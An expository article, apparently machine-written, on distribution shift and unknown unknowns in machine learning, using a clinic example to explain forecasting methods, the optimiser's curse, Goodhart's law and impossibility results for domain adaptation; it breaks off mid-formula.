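# Optimising for an unknown future: why no forecast covers unknown unknowns, and what ensembles, monitoring and retraining can do

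## What a distribution shift is, and what makes one an unknown unknown

A distribution shift is a difference between the environment in which people train a predictive system and the environment in which they use it. An environment here is the process that, at a given time or place, produces inputs and outcomes such as a hospital's patients and their illnesses, or a bank's applicants and their repayments. The term comes from statistics and machine learning, but the same problem affects anyone who picks a policy because it worked in the past and applies it after conditions have changed. Some shifts are easy to foresee, such as the change in how a road looks between noon and night. Others, the unknown unknowns, have causes that nobody had thought of when they chose the system or policy. It is an open question how far any method of choosing can allow for them in advance.

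### Fitting a rule to the past

Supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, starts from past cases with known outcomes. Each case has inputs, written X, and a true outcome or label, written Y. A loss function puts a number on each possible error, and training means searching a set of candidate rules for the one with the smallest average loss on the past cases. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, calls this empirical risk minimisation. The quantity that matters to the user is the risk, meaning the expected loss over everything the environment could produce. Nobody can observe that, so the average over the sample stands in for it:

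average loss on n past cases = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

Vapnik's theory explains when the substitution is safe. Given enough independent cases and a set of candidate rules that is not too rich, the average loss is close to the risk for every candidate at once, so the rule that did best on the sample is also nearly the best in the environment. The bounds hold for any underlying distribution, but only if it stays the same. Vapnik assumes that the inputs come from one distribution and the outcomes from one conditional distribution, both "fixed but unknown", so the guarantee does not carry over from one environment to another.

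Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the missing part as a separate term. If P is the training distribution and Q the distribution in use, then

risk under Q = risk under P + the price of moving from P to Q.

More data from P improve the estimate of the first term on the right but don't change the second, which can be zero or very large depending on how Q relates to P.

Suppose, for example, that a clinic wants to predict which of its patients have a certain illness, and half of them do. It has two inputs, a lab test and a record of whether the patient visits often. The lab test is right 80% of the time. Ill people tend to visit more, so treating frequent visits as a sign of illness is right 90% of the time. The two inputs are independent given whether the patient is ill, which means that among ill patients, and also among healthy ones, an error in one input doesn't change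 the chance of an error in the other.

The choice between the two inputs matters only when they disagree, as when a patient has a negative test but visits often. Ill patients with this combination make up 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 9% of all patients, and healthy ones make up 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 4%. Nine in thirteen of them, about 69%, are therefore ill, so it is better to go by the visit record. The same is true when the test is positive and visits are infrequent. The best rule on past data is to follow the visit record every time, which is right for 90% of patients, compared with 80% for a rule based on the test alone. With ample past data, empirical risk minimisation picks the visit-record rule, which is the correct choice by the method's own standard.

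### Three types of shift

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y factors in two ways, P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but the objects keep the same labels.

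In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. The standard example is medical, where Y is the disease and X is the symptoms. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become more or less common while its symptoms stay the same. For example, more of a doctor's patients have influenza in January than in July, but influenza causes much the same cough in both months.

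In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. In the textbook's example, the right word for the same soft drink depends on where in the United States one asks. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest of the three types of shift to adapt to, since P(Y|X) is what a supervised model tries to estimate. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists the same three types for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many uses, and reports that they too can make unacceptable errors under shift.

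Real cases are harder to classify. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) uses a cough before and during the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of label shift. The cough was the same, but it became much more likely to mean a coronavirus infection. So P(Y|X) changed too, as Bayes' rule generally requires when P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. (Valdenegro-Toro's definition is unusual in holding P(X) fixed instead.) The three names are best read as claims about which part stays the same. Zhao thinks the most common mistake in this area is naming the shift without checking that the assumed stability is plausible.

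### Hidden causes, proxies and decoupling

Soft drinks might suggest that concept shift needs somebody to redefine a word. It doesn't. A change in something that nobody measures is enough.

The best-known kind of hidden cause is a confounder, a cause, often unmeasured, that affects two variables and so makes them correlate. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, use the severity of a disease. Severe patients are more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover, so in the records treatment goes together with poor recovery, even if the drug helps everyone who takes it. Suppose severe cases then become rare. The recovery rate among treated patients rises, and the drug works exactly as it did before. With U for the hidden variable, the arithmetic is

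P(Y|X) = sum over u of P(Y|X,u) × P(u|X).

Even if the first factor on the right stays exactly the same, the left-hand side generally changes when the mix of hidden circumstances in the second factor changes. A model without access to U can learn only the left-hand side.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, point out that a confounder of this sort does not fit the three-way classification, because when U affects both X and Y, a change in the distribution of U can shift P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all at once. In their small simulation, the average of U differed between environments, and Y rose with X within each one. A linear regression on the pooled data, using X alone, found the opposite slope, so minimising average error produced a rule with the wrong sign in every environment it was trained on. The regression recovered the right sign when it also included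 summary statistics of X for each environment, such as the mean, which carried some information about the hidden U.

Confounders matter for prediction because many inputs are proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of the ones they care about. Decoupling occurs when the correlation between a proxy and the quantity it stands for breaks. Sometimes using the proxy breaks the correlation, as Goodhart's law describes. In the textbook's example, if a lender grants loans to applicants who wear Oxford shoes, all applicants will soon wear them, but repayment won't improve. Often, though, the correlation breaks for reasons unrelated to the model.

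At the clinic, the visit record is a proxy for illness. Suppose the clinic installs a new booking system that calls patients in on a schedule unrelated to their health. Half of all patients still visit often, but healthy patients are now as likely to do so as ill ones. The visit record no longer helps to identify who is ill, while the lab test works as before.

| Lab test | Visits | Share of patients, before | Of these, ill | Share of patients, after | Of these, ill |
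|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | frequent | 37% | 97% | 25% | 80% |
| negative | frequent | 13% | 69% | 25% | 20% |
| positive | infrequent | 13% | 31% | 25% | 80% |
| negative | infrequent | 37% | 3% | 25% | 20% |

The old rule still uses the visit record, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, no better than chance. The rule based on the test alone would have stayed at 80%, which is now the highest accuracy possible with these two inputs.

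The measured variables (visits, illness and the test) still mean what they did before. The formula above shows where the change comes from if U is the booking system that handles a given patient. Among frequent visitors, 90% are ill under the old system and 50% under the new one. With a share q of patients on the new system, the proportion who are ill is therefore 0.9 − 0.4q, which falls from 90% to 50% as the rollout proceeds. The booking system is not strictly a confounder, because it affects visits but not illness. In the classification of Barboza and colleagues, the change is closest to structural drift, a change in which variables cause which, because the schedule replaces illness as a cause of visits.

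The combination of inputs also changes, so this is not a pure concept shift either. The test and the record agree for 74% of patients before the shift and 50% after it. Checking each input separately would not reveal this, because half of the patients test positive and half visit often both before and after. "Concept shift" is still the right short name, since the change in P(Y|X) is what makes the rule fail.

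A different event could have produced the same figure. Suppose the old booking system had stayed and the illness had become rarer, affecting 10% of patients instead of 50%. The share of ill patients among frequent visitors would then also be 50%, because as many ill people (0.1 × 0.9) as healthy people (0.9 × 0.1) would come often. Yet the visit record would still match the truth for 90% of patients. Barboza and colleagues argue in general terms that similar statistical changes can have different causes and call for different responses. In the clinic, one would keep using the record if the illness had become rarer, but drop it if the booking system had changed.

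### Known chances, listed possibilities and unlisted ones

Whether the booking system is an unknown unknown depends on what the people who chose the rule had in mind when they chose it. Three versions of the story show the different degrees of ignorance.

The shift in the data is the same in all three cases. In the first, the clinic belongs to a large chain, which has records of how often its clinics replace their booking systems and what happens to visits when they do, so the change is uncertain but its probability is known. In the second, the managers have talked about a new system, and the model's builders have written "booking system changes" on a list of things that could go wrong, but they have no basis for saying how likely it is. In the third, the builders never thought of booking as relevant to diagnosis.

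The economist Frank Knight distinguished the first two in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances is known, by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases in which it is not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. Insurance deals with risk, while most business judgment, in Knight's view, deals with uncertainty. He also briefly mentioned a further factor, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that one can hardly count them as errors of judgment.

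The popular name for that last category comes from Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, at a press conference on 12 February 2002. Asked about reports that there was no evidence of a direct link between Iraq and terrorist organisations, he distinguished known knowns from known unknowns and then added, "But there're also unknown unknowns; the ones we don't know we don't know" (transcript of CNN's *Pentagon Briefing*, 2002). Rumsfeld's memoir *Known and Unknown* (author's note dated 2010) traces a variant of the phrase to William Graham, a former NASA administrator who sat with him on a commission on missile threats. The commission's members worried that some intelligence briefers treated a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it was not happening. A model's builders make the same mistake when they assume that a change will not happen because it does not appear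 in their data.

The two vocabularies do not match exactly, and authors relate them differently. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) treats Knightian uncertainty and unknown unknowns as names for the same thing. *Dark Speculation* (2025), on the analysis of risks from advanced AI, distinguishes them. In its account, Knight's uncertainty concerns events that one can list without being able to assign them probabilities, whereas the "radical uncertainty" of the economists John Kay and Mervyn King includes events that nobody has conceived of. The distinction is worth keeping because people can prepare for each item on a list without knowing its probability, but not for an item missing from the list. Here, a known unknown is a possibility that somebody has listed but whose value or timing is uncertain, whether or not its probability is known. An unknown unknown is a possibility that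 matters but is on nobody's list when the choice is made. Whether such a possibility can have a probability is disputed.

Some unknowns can be partly anticipated. Valdenegro-Toro describes classifiers whose only classes are cats and dogs, so they assign every input to one of the two. A designer can add a "neither" output, which provides for foxes and ducks without naming them. But this covers only the kind of gap the designer thought of, an unfamiliar animal. A "neither" output wouldn't help at the clinic, because every patient after the change has a familiar test result and visit record, so no case looks unusual.

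The clinic's problem is whether a procedure can use only what is available before the change to choose a rule that does well after it. Before the change, the builders have as many past cases as they like, whatever they know about medicine and clinics, and any assumptions they choose to make, but the booking system is not on their list. Their candidates already include a rule that will be right for 80% of patients after the change, though on all the past data it ranks below the rule whose accuracy will fall to 50%.

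## Optimising for a forecast of the future

The most direct way to choose a rule for a changing environment is to forecast the change and pick the rule that does best in the forecast. A projected future is the description of the coming environment that people infer from past data and assumptions, and then optimise for. Optimising for a projected future can work better than optimising for the past average when change follows a pattern. For example, if customers' tastes drift steadily in one direction, forecasters can see the drift in past records, while the average customer of the last ten years is a poor guide to next year's customers.

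### The Prognosticator algorithm

*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Time is divided into episodes, such as one day of a diabetic patient's insulin doses, and the environment can change from one episode to the next. The paper's algorithm, Prognosticator, searches for the policy that is forecast to perform best in future episodes.

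To see a policy's trend, one needs its performance in past episodes, including episodes in which a different policy was in use. At the clinic this is easy. The label shows whether each patient was ill, so the builders can score any rule on any past year. In reinforcement learning, the records show only what followed the actions that the old policy took. Importance weighting corrects for this. Suppose the old policy gave a high dose 20% of the time and a candidate policy would do so 60% of the time. Each high dose in the records then counts 0.6/0.2 = 3 times and each low dose 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times, so the weighted rewards match, on average, what the candidate would have earned. Over an episode with several steps, the ratios multiply:

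estimated performance in an episode = sum over steps t of (product of π/β up to step t) × γᵗ × reward at step t

Here π and β are the probabilities that the candidate and the old policy assign to the recorded action, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The estimate is right on average as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take, but it can be very noisy, because the ratios are multiplied across steps. Ten steps with a ratio of 3 each produce a weight of 59,049.

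This gives one performance estimate per past episode for the candidate policy. The algorithm then fits a regression curve to these estimates over time, either a straight line or a combination of sine and cosine waves, and extends the curve to the coming episodes. It only needs to model how performance varies over time, not the environment.

The remaining step is to improve the candidate. With ordinary least squares, the forecast is a weighted sum of the past estimates,

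forecast = w₁ × estimate₁ + … + wₖ × estimateₖ,

and the weights depend only on when the episodes took place. The gradient of the forecast, which is the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters to raise it fastest, is therefore the same weighted sum of the gradients of the past estimates. The algorithm takes a small step in that direction, recalculates and repeats. It also gives the policy a bonus for randomness, because a nearly deterministic policy would stop exploring and make later importance weights noisier.

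Some of the weights are negative. For a straight line through four equally spaced points, the weights for forecasting the fifth are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The algorithm therefore moves towards policies that would have done well recently and badly long ago, because their performance is improving. A method that averages all past data, or gradually discounts old data, has no negative weights, so it can't prefer a policy that has always been worse than another but is catching up.

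Chandak and colleagues tested two versions of Prognosticator in three simulations: insulin dosing for a patient whose body parameters oscillated, product recommendations for a user whose interests followed seasonal cycles, and an agent chasing a moving goal. One rival method fine-tuned the policy on the latest data, and the other optimised it over all data so far. Both got worse quickly as the environment changed faster, while Prognosticator held up better. In the insulin task, only the version that used importance weights in the regression to reduce noise did so. The tests suited the method, because at least two of the three environments changed in cycles and the regression used sine and cosine curves.

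The conditions are strict. The agent's actions must not affect how the environment changes, every policy's performance must vary smoothly over time, and the noise must not be correlated from one episode to the next. Chandak and colleagues concede that if the environment changes arbitrarily, there is "little hope of finding a good policy" for the future. Smoothness is a linking assumption, meaning a claim the data don't establish about how the future environment resembles past ones.

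### A trend at the clinic, and a change that is not on it

Suppose the visit record's 90% accuracy is the latest of four yearly figures, 96, 94, 92 and 90%, while the lab test has stayed at 80%. With the weights above, the straight-line forecast for year 5 is

−0.5 × 96 + 0 × 94 + 0.5 × 92 + 1 × 90 = 88%,

so it still looks better to follow the record. If the decline continues, the record and the test are level in year 9. The forecast for year 10 is 78%, and the clinic switches to the test at exactly the right time.

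Using the average of all past years would be much worse. That average falls by only one point a year and doesn't drop below 80% until the clinic has the figures for year 18, when the record is right for just 62% of patients. Using only the latest year would be nearly as good as using the forecast. The clinic would switch in year 11, one year late, and lose two percentage points of accuracy for that year. When change is slow compared with the time between updates, a forecast adds little to the most recent data.

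Now suppose the clinic installs the new booking system at the start of year 5. The forecast is still 88%, because it uses the same four figures, but the record is right for only 50% of patients. The four figures fit both futures equally well, and one can prove that past data alone are never enough to choose between such futures.

The straight line also does badly after the jump. Two years into the new system, the series is 96, 94, 92, 90, 50, 50. The forecast for year 7 is 42%, which is worse than guessing, but the actual figure will stay at 50%. The error arises because the regression treats a single drop as a steady decline. Chandak and colleagues suggest adding a method that detects breaks in the series, which could help in the years after a jump but not in the year it happens.

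### Forecasting a model's parameters

Some researchers have tried to forecast a neural network itself. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A company that updates its model every month might hope to predict next month's version from the earlier versions it has saved. Researchers call the aim temporal generalisation, meaning good performance on later data without access to any of it. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested two ways of doing this.

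Interpolation takes a weighted average of the past versions' parameters, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. Using the latest model unchanged is the special case in which it gets all the weight. In another special case, downscaling, one multiplies the latest parameters by a number slightly below 1 (about 0.957 for the 70-million-parameter model), in the hope of making the model less overconfident. Extrapolation instead continues the latest movement beyond the past versions:

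new parameters = latest + α × (latest − previous),

where α sets how far to go.

Two of the tasks, predicting text and summarising articles, used monthly news data from 2012 to 2016 and models with 70 and 770 million parameters. The other four were classification tasks with smaller networks. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on those four tasks in later years.

| Task | Latest model | Latest, downscaled | Average of past models | Extrapolation | One model trained on all past data |
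|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook portraits | 92.6 | 92.6 | 87.3 | 81.8 | 92.1 |
| Topic of news headlines | 70.6 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 66.3 | 69.4 |
| Subject of scientific papers from titles | 47.3 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 42.8 |
| Land use from satellite images | 32.3 | 32.3 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 32.8 |

No method consistently beat the latest model. Extrapolation did worst in every row of the results table. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, averaged 9.27 on news summaries over two future years, compared with 7.58 for the latest model and 7.56 for the downscaled one.

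A better step size, α, would not have made it work. For the news summaries, Madaan and colleagues also chose α using future data, which a real user would not have. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, and a negative α moves the parameters against the trend.

Part of the difficulty is specific to neural networks, in which many different sets of parameters compute the same function. The difference between two saved versions can therefore reflect accidents of training as well as changes in the world. Madaan and colleagues show this with artificial data in which the true relationship drifts along a smooth curve. Extrapolating the parameters worked well for a linear model, which has only one correct set of them, but was unreliable for a neural network on the same problem.

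Other methods have got better results by forecasting something smaller. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (Liu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes one version of a model for each past period and summarises the differences between versions in a few dimensions. It forecasts where the next period will lie in that summary, then averages the versions, with more weight on those closest to the forecast. The method averaged 96.0% accuracy on later yearbook portraits, compared with 88.5% for one model trained on all the past data. On headlines, accuracy rose only from 71.5% to 72.1%. The comparison left out a model trained only on the latest period, which was very hard to beat in Madaan and colleagues' tests.

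*Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) does include the latest model in its comparison. Its method writes each period's adjustment to a pretrained model as a product of three matrices, keeps the two large outer ones fixed, and forecasts only the small middle one. With models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method came first in 14 of 15 settings, including nine of the ten with real-world data. So extrapolation can beat the latest model, and the negative result of 2025 applies to the methods tested then, not to forecasting in general.

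The newer methods still need the same kind of condition as Prognosticator. Liu and colleagues assume smooth shifts with moderate changes between neighbouring periods, and Cai and colleagues assume coherent evolution "rather than arbitrary changes". Madaan and colleagues conclude from their failures that the key is to find reasonable assumptions about how the data-generating process changes, not to design new algorithms. Changes in portrait fashions and news vocabulary plausibly meet such assumptions much of the time, but the installation of a booking system does not.

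### Forecasting when a known change will come

Even someone who knows what kind of change is possible may be unable to forecast its timing. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studied an environment that switches between two regimes, calm and crisis. Let π be the share of crisis in the training data and p its share in the future, and let R₀ and R₁ be a model's risk in calm and in crisis. Then

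future risk − training risk = (p − π) × (R₁ − R₀).

At the clinic, if we treat the new booking system as the crisis, π is 0, R₀ is 10% and R₁ is 50%. The error rate therefore rises by 40 percentage points if the new system handles every patient and by 20 if it handles half of them. The formula is exact, but we need to know p to use it.

Poudel took 25 years of daily prices for ten stock-market indices and used a statistical model to label each day calm or crisis. Poudel then trained five kinds of predictor on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, and tested them on the following two years, across 84 such windows. For each window Poudel computed a penalty, the difference in crisis share between the training and test years multiplied by a measure of how easily one can tell the regimes apart. When Poudel used the actual crisis share in the test years,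 the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the size of the performance gap (95% interval 0.635 to 0.801). When Poudel estimated that share from the training data alone, the correlation was 0.084 (−0.097 to 0.272), indistinguishable from zero. The regimes were easy to tell apart, with that measure averaging 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, so poor separation does not explain the weak correlation.

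Poudel calculated the performance gap from the same crisis shares that went into the penalty, so the high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The low correlation may overstate how unpredictable crises are, because the training-only estimate replaced the future crisis share with the probability of moving from calm to crisis on the next day. If crises are rare but long, that probability is far below the share of crisis days over two years, and even a perfect estimate of it would have been a poor forecast of the share. The study shows only that one simple estimator failed, which is not enough to support Poudel's claim that the condition for a zero gap is "empirically unreachable".

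The crises in this study were also known unknowns. Both regimes were defined in advance, and the training data could contain examples of each. An unknown unknown is a regime that nobody has defined, so nobody can forecast its share.

### The optimiser's curse

All forecasts contain errors, so choosing the policy with the best forecast favours policies whose forecasts happen to be too optimistic. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen policy therefore does worse than forecast on average, even if every forecast is unbiased.

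Suppose 100 policies all have a true value of 0, and each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest forecast is then just the largest of 100 random errors. If F(v) is the chance that one forecast is below v, the chance that all 100 are below v is F(v)¹⁰⁰. This equals one half at v ≈ 2.46, so the highest forecast exceeds 2.46 about half the time. Its average is about 2.5, although the chosen policy's true value is 0.

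The disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a decreasing rate. It is 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten, according to Smith and Winkler's figures, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. It is about 2 for 30 options, according to a textbook passage in the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Ben-Haim also gives a short general proof. Let A be the policy with the highest forecast and B the policy that is truly best. A's forecast is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most as high as B's, so

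A's forecast − A's true value ≥ B's forecast − B's true value.

B is the same policy whatever the forecasts are, and the forecasts are unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero and the left-hand side averages zero or more.

The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and when they are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected these figures from the original paper's 0.22 and 0.05 after finding an error in their simulation. Positively correlated errors also weaken the effect, because an error that raises all the forecasts equally gives no option an advantage.

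A good choice can still have a disappointing result. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, emphasises that the problem is the estimate of what the decision will bring, not the decision. If all the forecasts are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest forecast is still the best bet. The choice itself can be wrong when some forecasts are less reliable than others. The blogger titotal explains in *The best cause will disappoint you* that an option can look best because its estimate is more uncertain.

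Suppose the clinic knows from long experience that the lab test is right for 80% of patients. The builders try 100 complicated rules, each of which will be right for 75% of next year's patients. Their forecasts for these rules have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest forecast will average about 75 + 2.5 × 3 = 82.5%. At least one forecast will be above 80% more than 99% of the time, so the builders will almost always replace the test with a worse rule.

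Extending a trend adds to the problem. If each yearly estimate has an independent error with standard deviation s, the error in a four-year average has a standard deviation of 0.5s. For the straight-line forecast, which weights the four years by −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, it is √1.5 × s, or about 1.22s. Switching from the average to the forecast raises the expected exaggeration for the best-looking of 100 equally good policies from about 1.3s to 3.1s. Forecasting avoids the delay of averaging, but it gives the optimiser more noise to select from. Chandak and colleagues found a related problem in which the policy could "overfit to the forecast" if the bonus for randomness was too small.

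Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with a prior estimate before choosing. If both true values and errors follow normal distributions,

adjusted value = prior mean + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (forecast − prior mean),

where τ is the spread of true values around the prior mean and σ is the spread of forecast errors. Suppose the builders know that complicated rules are usually right for about 75% of patients, give or take 1 point. The multiplier is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, the forecast of 82.5% shrinks to 75.75%, and they keep the test.

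This works if they have the right distributions, and Ben-Haim asks where to get them. Past forecast errors are the obvious source, but they reflect only the kinds of error that have already occurred. The four yearly figures in the visit record lie exactly on a line, so adjusting for past errors would barely change the forecast of 88%.

### Goodhart's law

The optimiser's curse is one form of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to break down when people start to rely on them to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. When people optimise for a projected future, the proxy is performance in the forecast and the goal is performance in the future that actually occurs.

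In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise. This is the optimiser's curse, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact proxy.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. A fitted curve may be accurate only in the middle of the data, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. If the clinic offered urgent treatment only to its ten most frequent visitors, it might find that most of them were coming every week for physiotherapy. A wide search for the policy with the best forecast carries the same risk, because the forecast for a policy very different from any that people have tried can be far too high.

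Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the relationship. If the clinic's managers made appointments harder to get, visits would fall, but no fewer people would be ill. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of choosing a site for windmills by its wind speed, when a large number of windmills would alter the wind. Such cases, and predictions that change what they predict, violate Prognosticator's condition that the change come from outside.

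In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the proxy for their own ends, like the loan applicants who buy Oxford shoes. Likewise, patients who wanted a certain prescription might visit more often if they learned that frequent visits led to the diagnosis.

The new booking system is none of these. In a Goodhart effect, as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, optimisation causes the relationship to collapse, but the clinic would have changed its bookings whichever rule the builders had chosen. Optimisation did, however, determine how much the clinic lost. The best rule for the projected future relied entirely on the visit record. It was expected to score 88%, 8 points above the test's 80%, but it scored 50%, 30 points below. A more precise estimate of the trend would have made the builders more confident of the 8-point gain without reducing the 30-point loss.

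## Why past data cannot pick out the right future

Prognosticator and the methods that forecast a model's parameters all rely on an assumption, such as smooth change, that the data do not establish. A better method would need one too. If two futures both fit all the observations so far, and the rules that do well in one do badly in the other, no analysis of those observations can ensure a good result in both.

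### The two-worlds argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The rule that a procedure selects depends only on the data and on the assumptions that people have built into the procedure.
2. Two different futures can fit all the data equally well.
3. The rule that is best in one of these futures is bad in the other.

Suppose a procedure does well in one of the two futures. In the other, it would have had the same data and assumptions, so it would have selected the same rule and done badly. Its success therefore comes from a linking assumption that is true only in the first future, not from the data.

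In world A, the clinic adopts the new booking system. The visit record stops being informative, but the lab test is still right for 80% of patients. In world B, the clinic keeps its old booking system, but the test's supplier changes one of its chemicals. Half of all patients then test positive whether or not they are ill, while the visit record is still right for 90%. Nobody at the clinic has thought of either change, and until one of them happens, the builders have the same records in both worlds.

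Following the visit record scores 50% in world A and 90% in world B. Following the lab test scores 80% and 50%. The builders can also mix the two. Suppose they follow the visit record for a share p of the patients whose inputs disagree and the test for the rest. (When the inputs agree, the choice makes no difference.) The accuracy is then

world A: 0.5p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.3p

world B: 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.4p

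A higher p raises accuracy in world B and lowers it in world A, so the worst-case accuracy is highest where the two accuracies are equal. This happens at p = 3/7, where both are about 67%.

| Rule | Before the change | World A (visit record fails) | World B (lab test fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the visit record | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Follow the lab test | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Follow the record in 3/7 of disagreements | 84% | 67% | 67% |

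No rule that uses only these two inputs has a higher worst-case score. If the clinic does not want to decide at random, it can classify as ill every patient whose inputs disagree, which scores 65% in world A and 70% in world B.

Experiments in the old environment don't help either. *ExpEvolve* (2026), on AI agents that make discoveries by trial and error, proves this for an agent that can choose its own experiments. If every experiment has the same distribution of results in both worlds, so do the whole series and the agent's final choice. Suppose that in each world every option except the best one loses at least Δ, and that the agent picks the option that is best in the first world with probability Q. Its expected loss is at least Δ(1 − Q) in the first world and at least ΔQ in the second, so in one of them it is at least Δ/2. If the clinic offered extra appointments to randomly chosen patients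 under the old booking system, for instance, the results would be the same whether world A or world B lay ahead.

### What unlabelled cases can add

If the builders waited until after the change and looked at the new patients' test results and visits, before anyone knew their diagnoses, they would know that something had changed, but not which input to stop using. In both worlds, one input has become random, so each of the four combinations of test result and visit frequency makes up 25% of patients.

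Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied this situation in general. Their learner has labelled cases from the old environment and unlabelled cases from the new one. They considered three assumptions that might link the two:

- The inputs have similar distributions in both environments.
- At least one candidate rule has a low error in both environments.
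- Covariate shift holds, so P(Y|X) stays the same.

The first two together are enough. Earlier work had shown that, for every candidate rule,

|error in new environment − error in old environment| ≤ distance between the input distributions + lowest combined error of any one rule.

If both terms on the right are small, a rule that does well on the old data also does well on the new. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition, whatever the learning algorithm.

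The proof uses old and new cases that lie very close together but never coincide. Suppose the inputs are numbers, with old cases at odd multiples of some tiny amount and new cases at even multiples, so that the two sets of inputs have almost the same distribution. Suppose also that every old case has the label 0. No old case shares an input with a new one, so covariate shift does not determine the new labels, which could all be 0 or all be 1. Whatever the learner predicts, its error rates under these two possibilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

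Assuming covariate shift would be much more useful at the clinic, because there are only four combinations of inputs and the old records cover them all. The assumption helps much less when the inputs are images or long medical histories, because a new case rarely matches an old one exactly.

Reweighting, a common way to use unlabelled data, counts old cases more heavily if they resemble the new ones. After the change at the clinic, an old patient whose inputs disagree would count as 0.25/0.13 = 1.92 patients, and one whose inputs agree as 0.25/0.37 = 0.68. On the reweighted records, the visit record is right for 83% of patients and the test for 64%. Reweighting therefore favours the visit record, which is correct in world B and wrong in world A.

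Ben-David and colleagues give a more extreme example. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels are all 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where they are 0. The candidate rules predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. On the old data the best threshold is 0.7. The new inputs all lie above 0.9, so this rule predicts 0 for all of them. After reweighting, only the old cases above 0.9 count. Their labels are all 1, so the threshold moves up to 1 and the rule predicts 1 for every new case. This cuts the error from 100% to 0 if the new labels are 1, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are 0. The learner has the same data in both cases. Covariate shift holds in the first case and fails in the second, so reweighting is safe here for someone who has good reason to believe that covariate shift holds.

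The same problem limits statistical tests of whether a system will fail in a new environment. *Learning to Test* (2026) considers a system observed under one range of conditions and then used under another. If enough of the new conditions fall outside the observed range, two systems can behave identically within that range even though only one meets the required standard in use. A test that gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time will then detect the one that fails at most 5% of the time.

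### Worlds that differ slightly in the past

Worlds A and B are exactly the same until the change. Rival explanations of real data usually differ a little, so a large enough sample might separate them. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculated how large a sample this takes. Suppose one of two known processes generated n noisy observations. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two processes over the range of the training data, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For any method of deciding between them,

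chance of picking the right process, in the worse of the two cases ≤ Φ(√n × ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The limit also applies to cross-validation, in which one repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and scores it on the rest. With 200 observations, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.071, no method can guarantee more than an 84% chance. With 2,000 observations the limit rises above 99.9%. If ε is zero, as at the clinic, it stays at 50% however many observations there are.

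A tiny gap in the past can become enormous later. Between −π and π, the curve sin x is almost the same as the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880,

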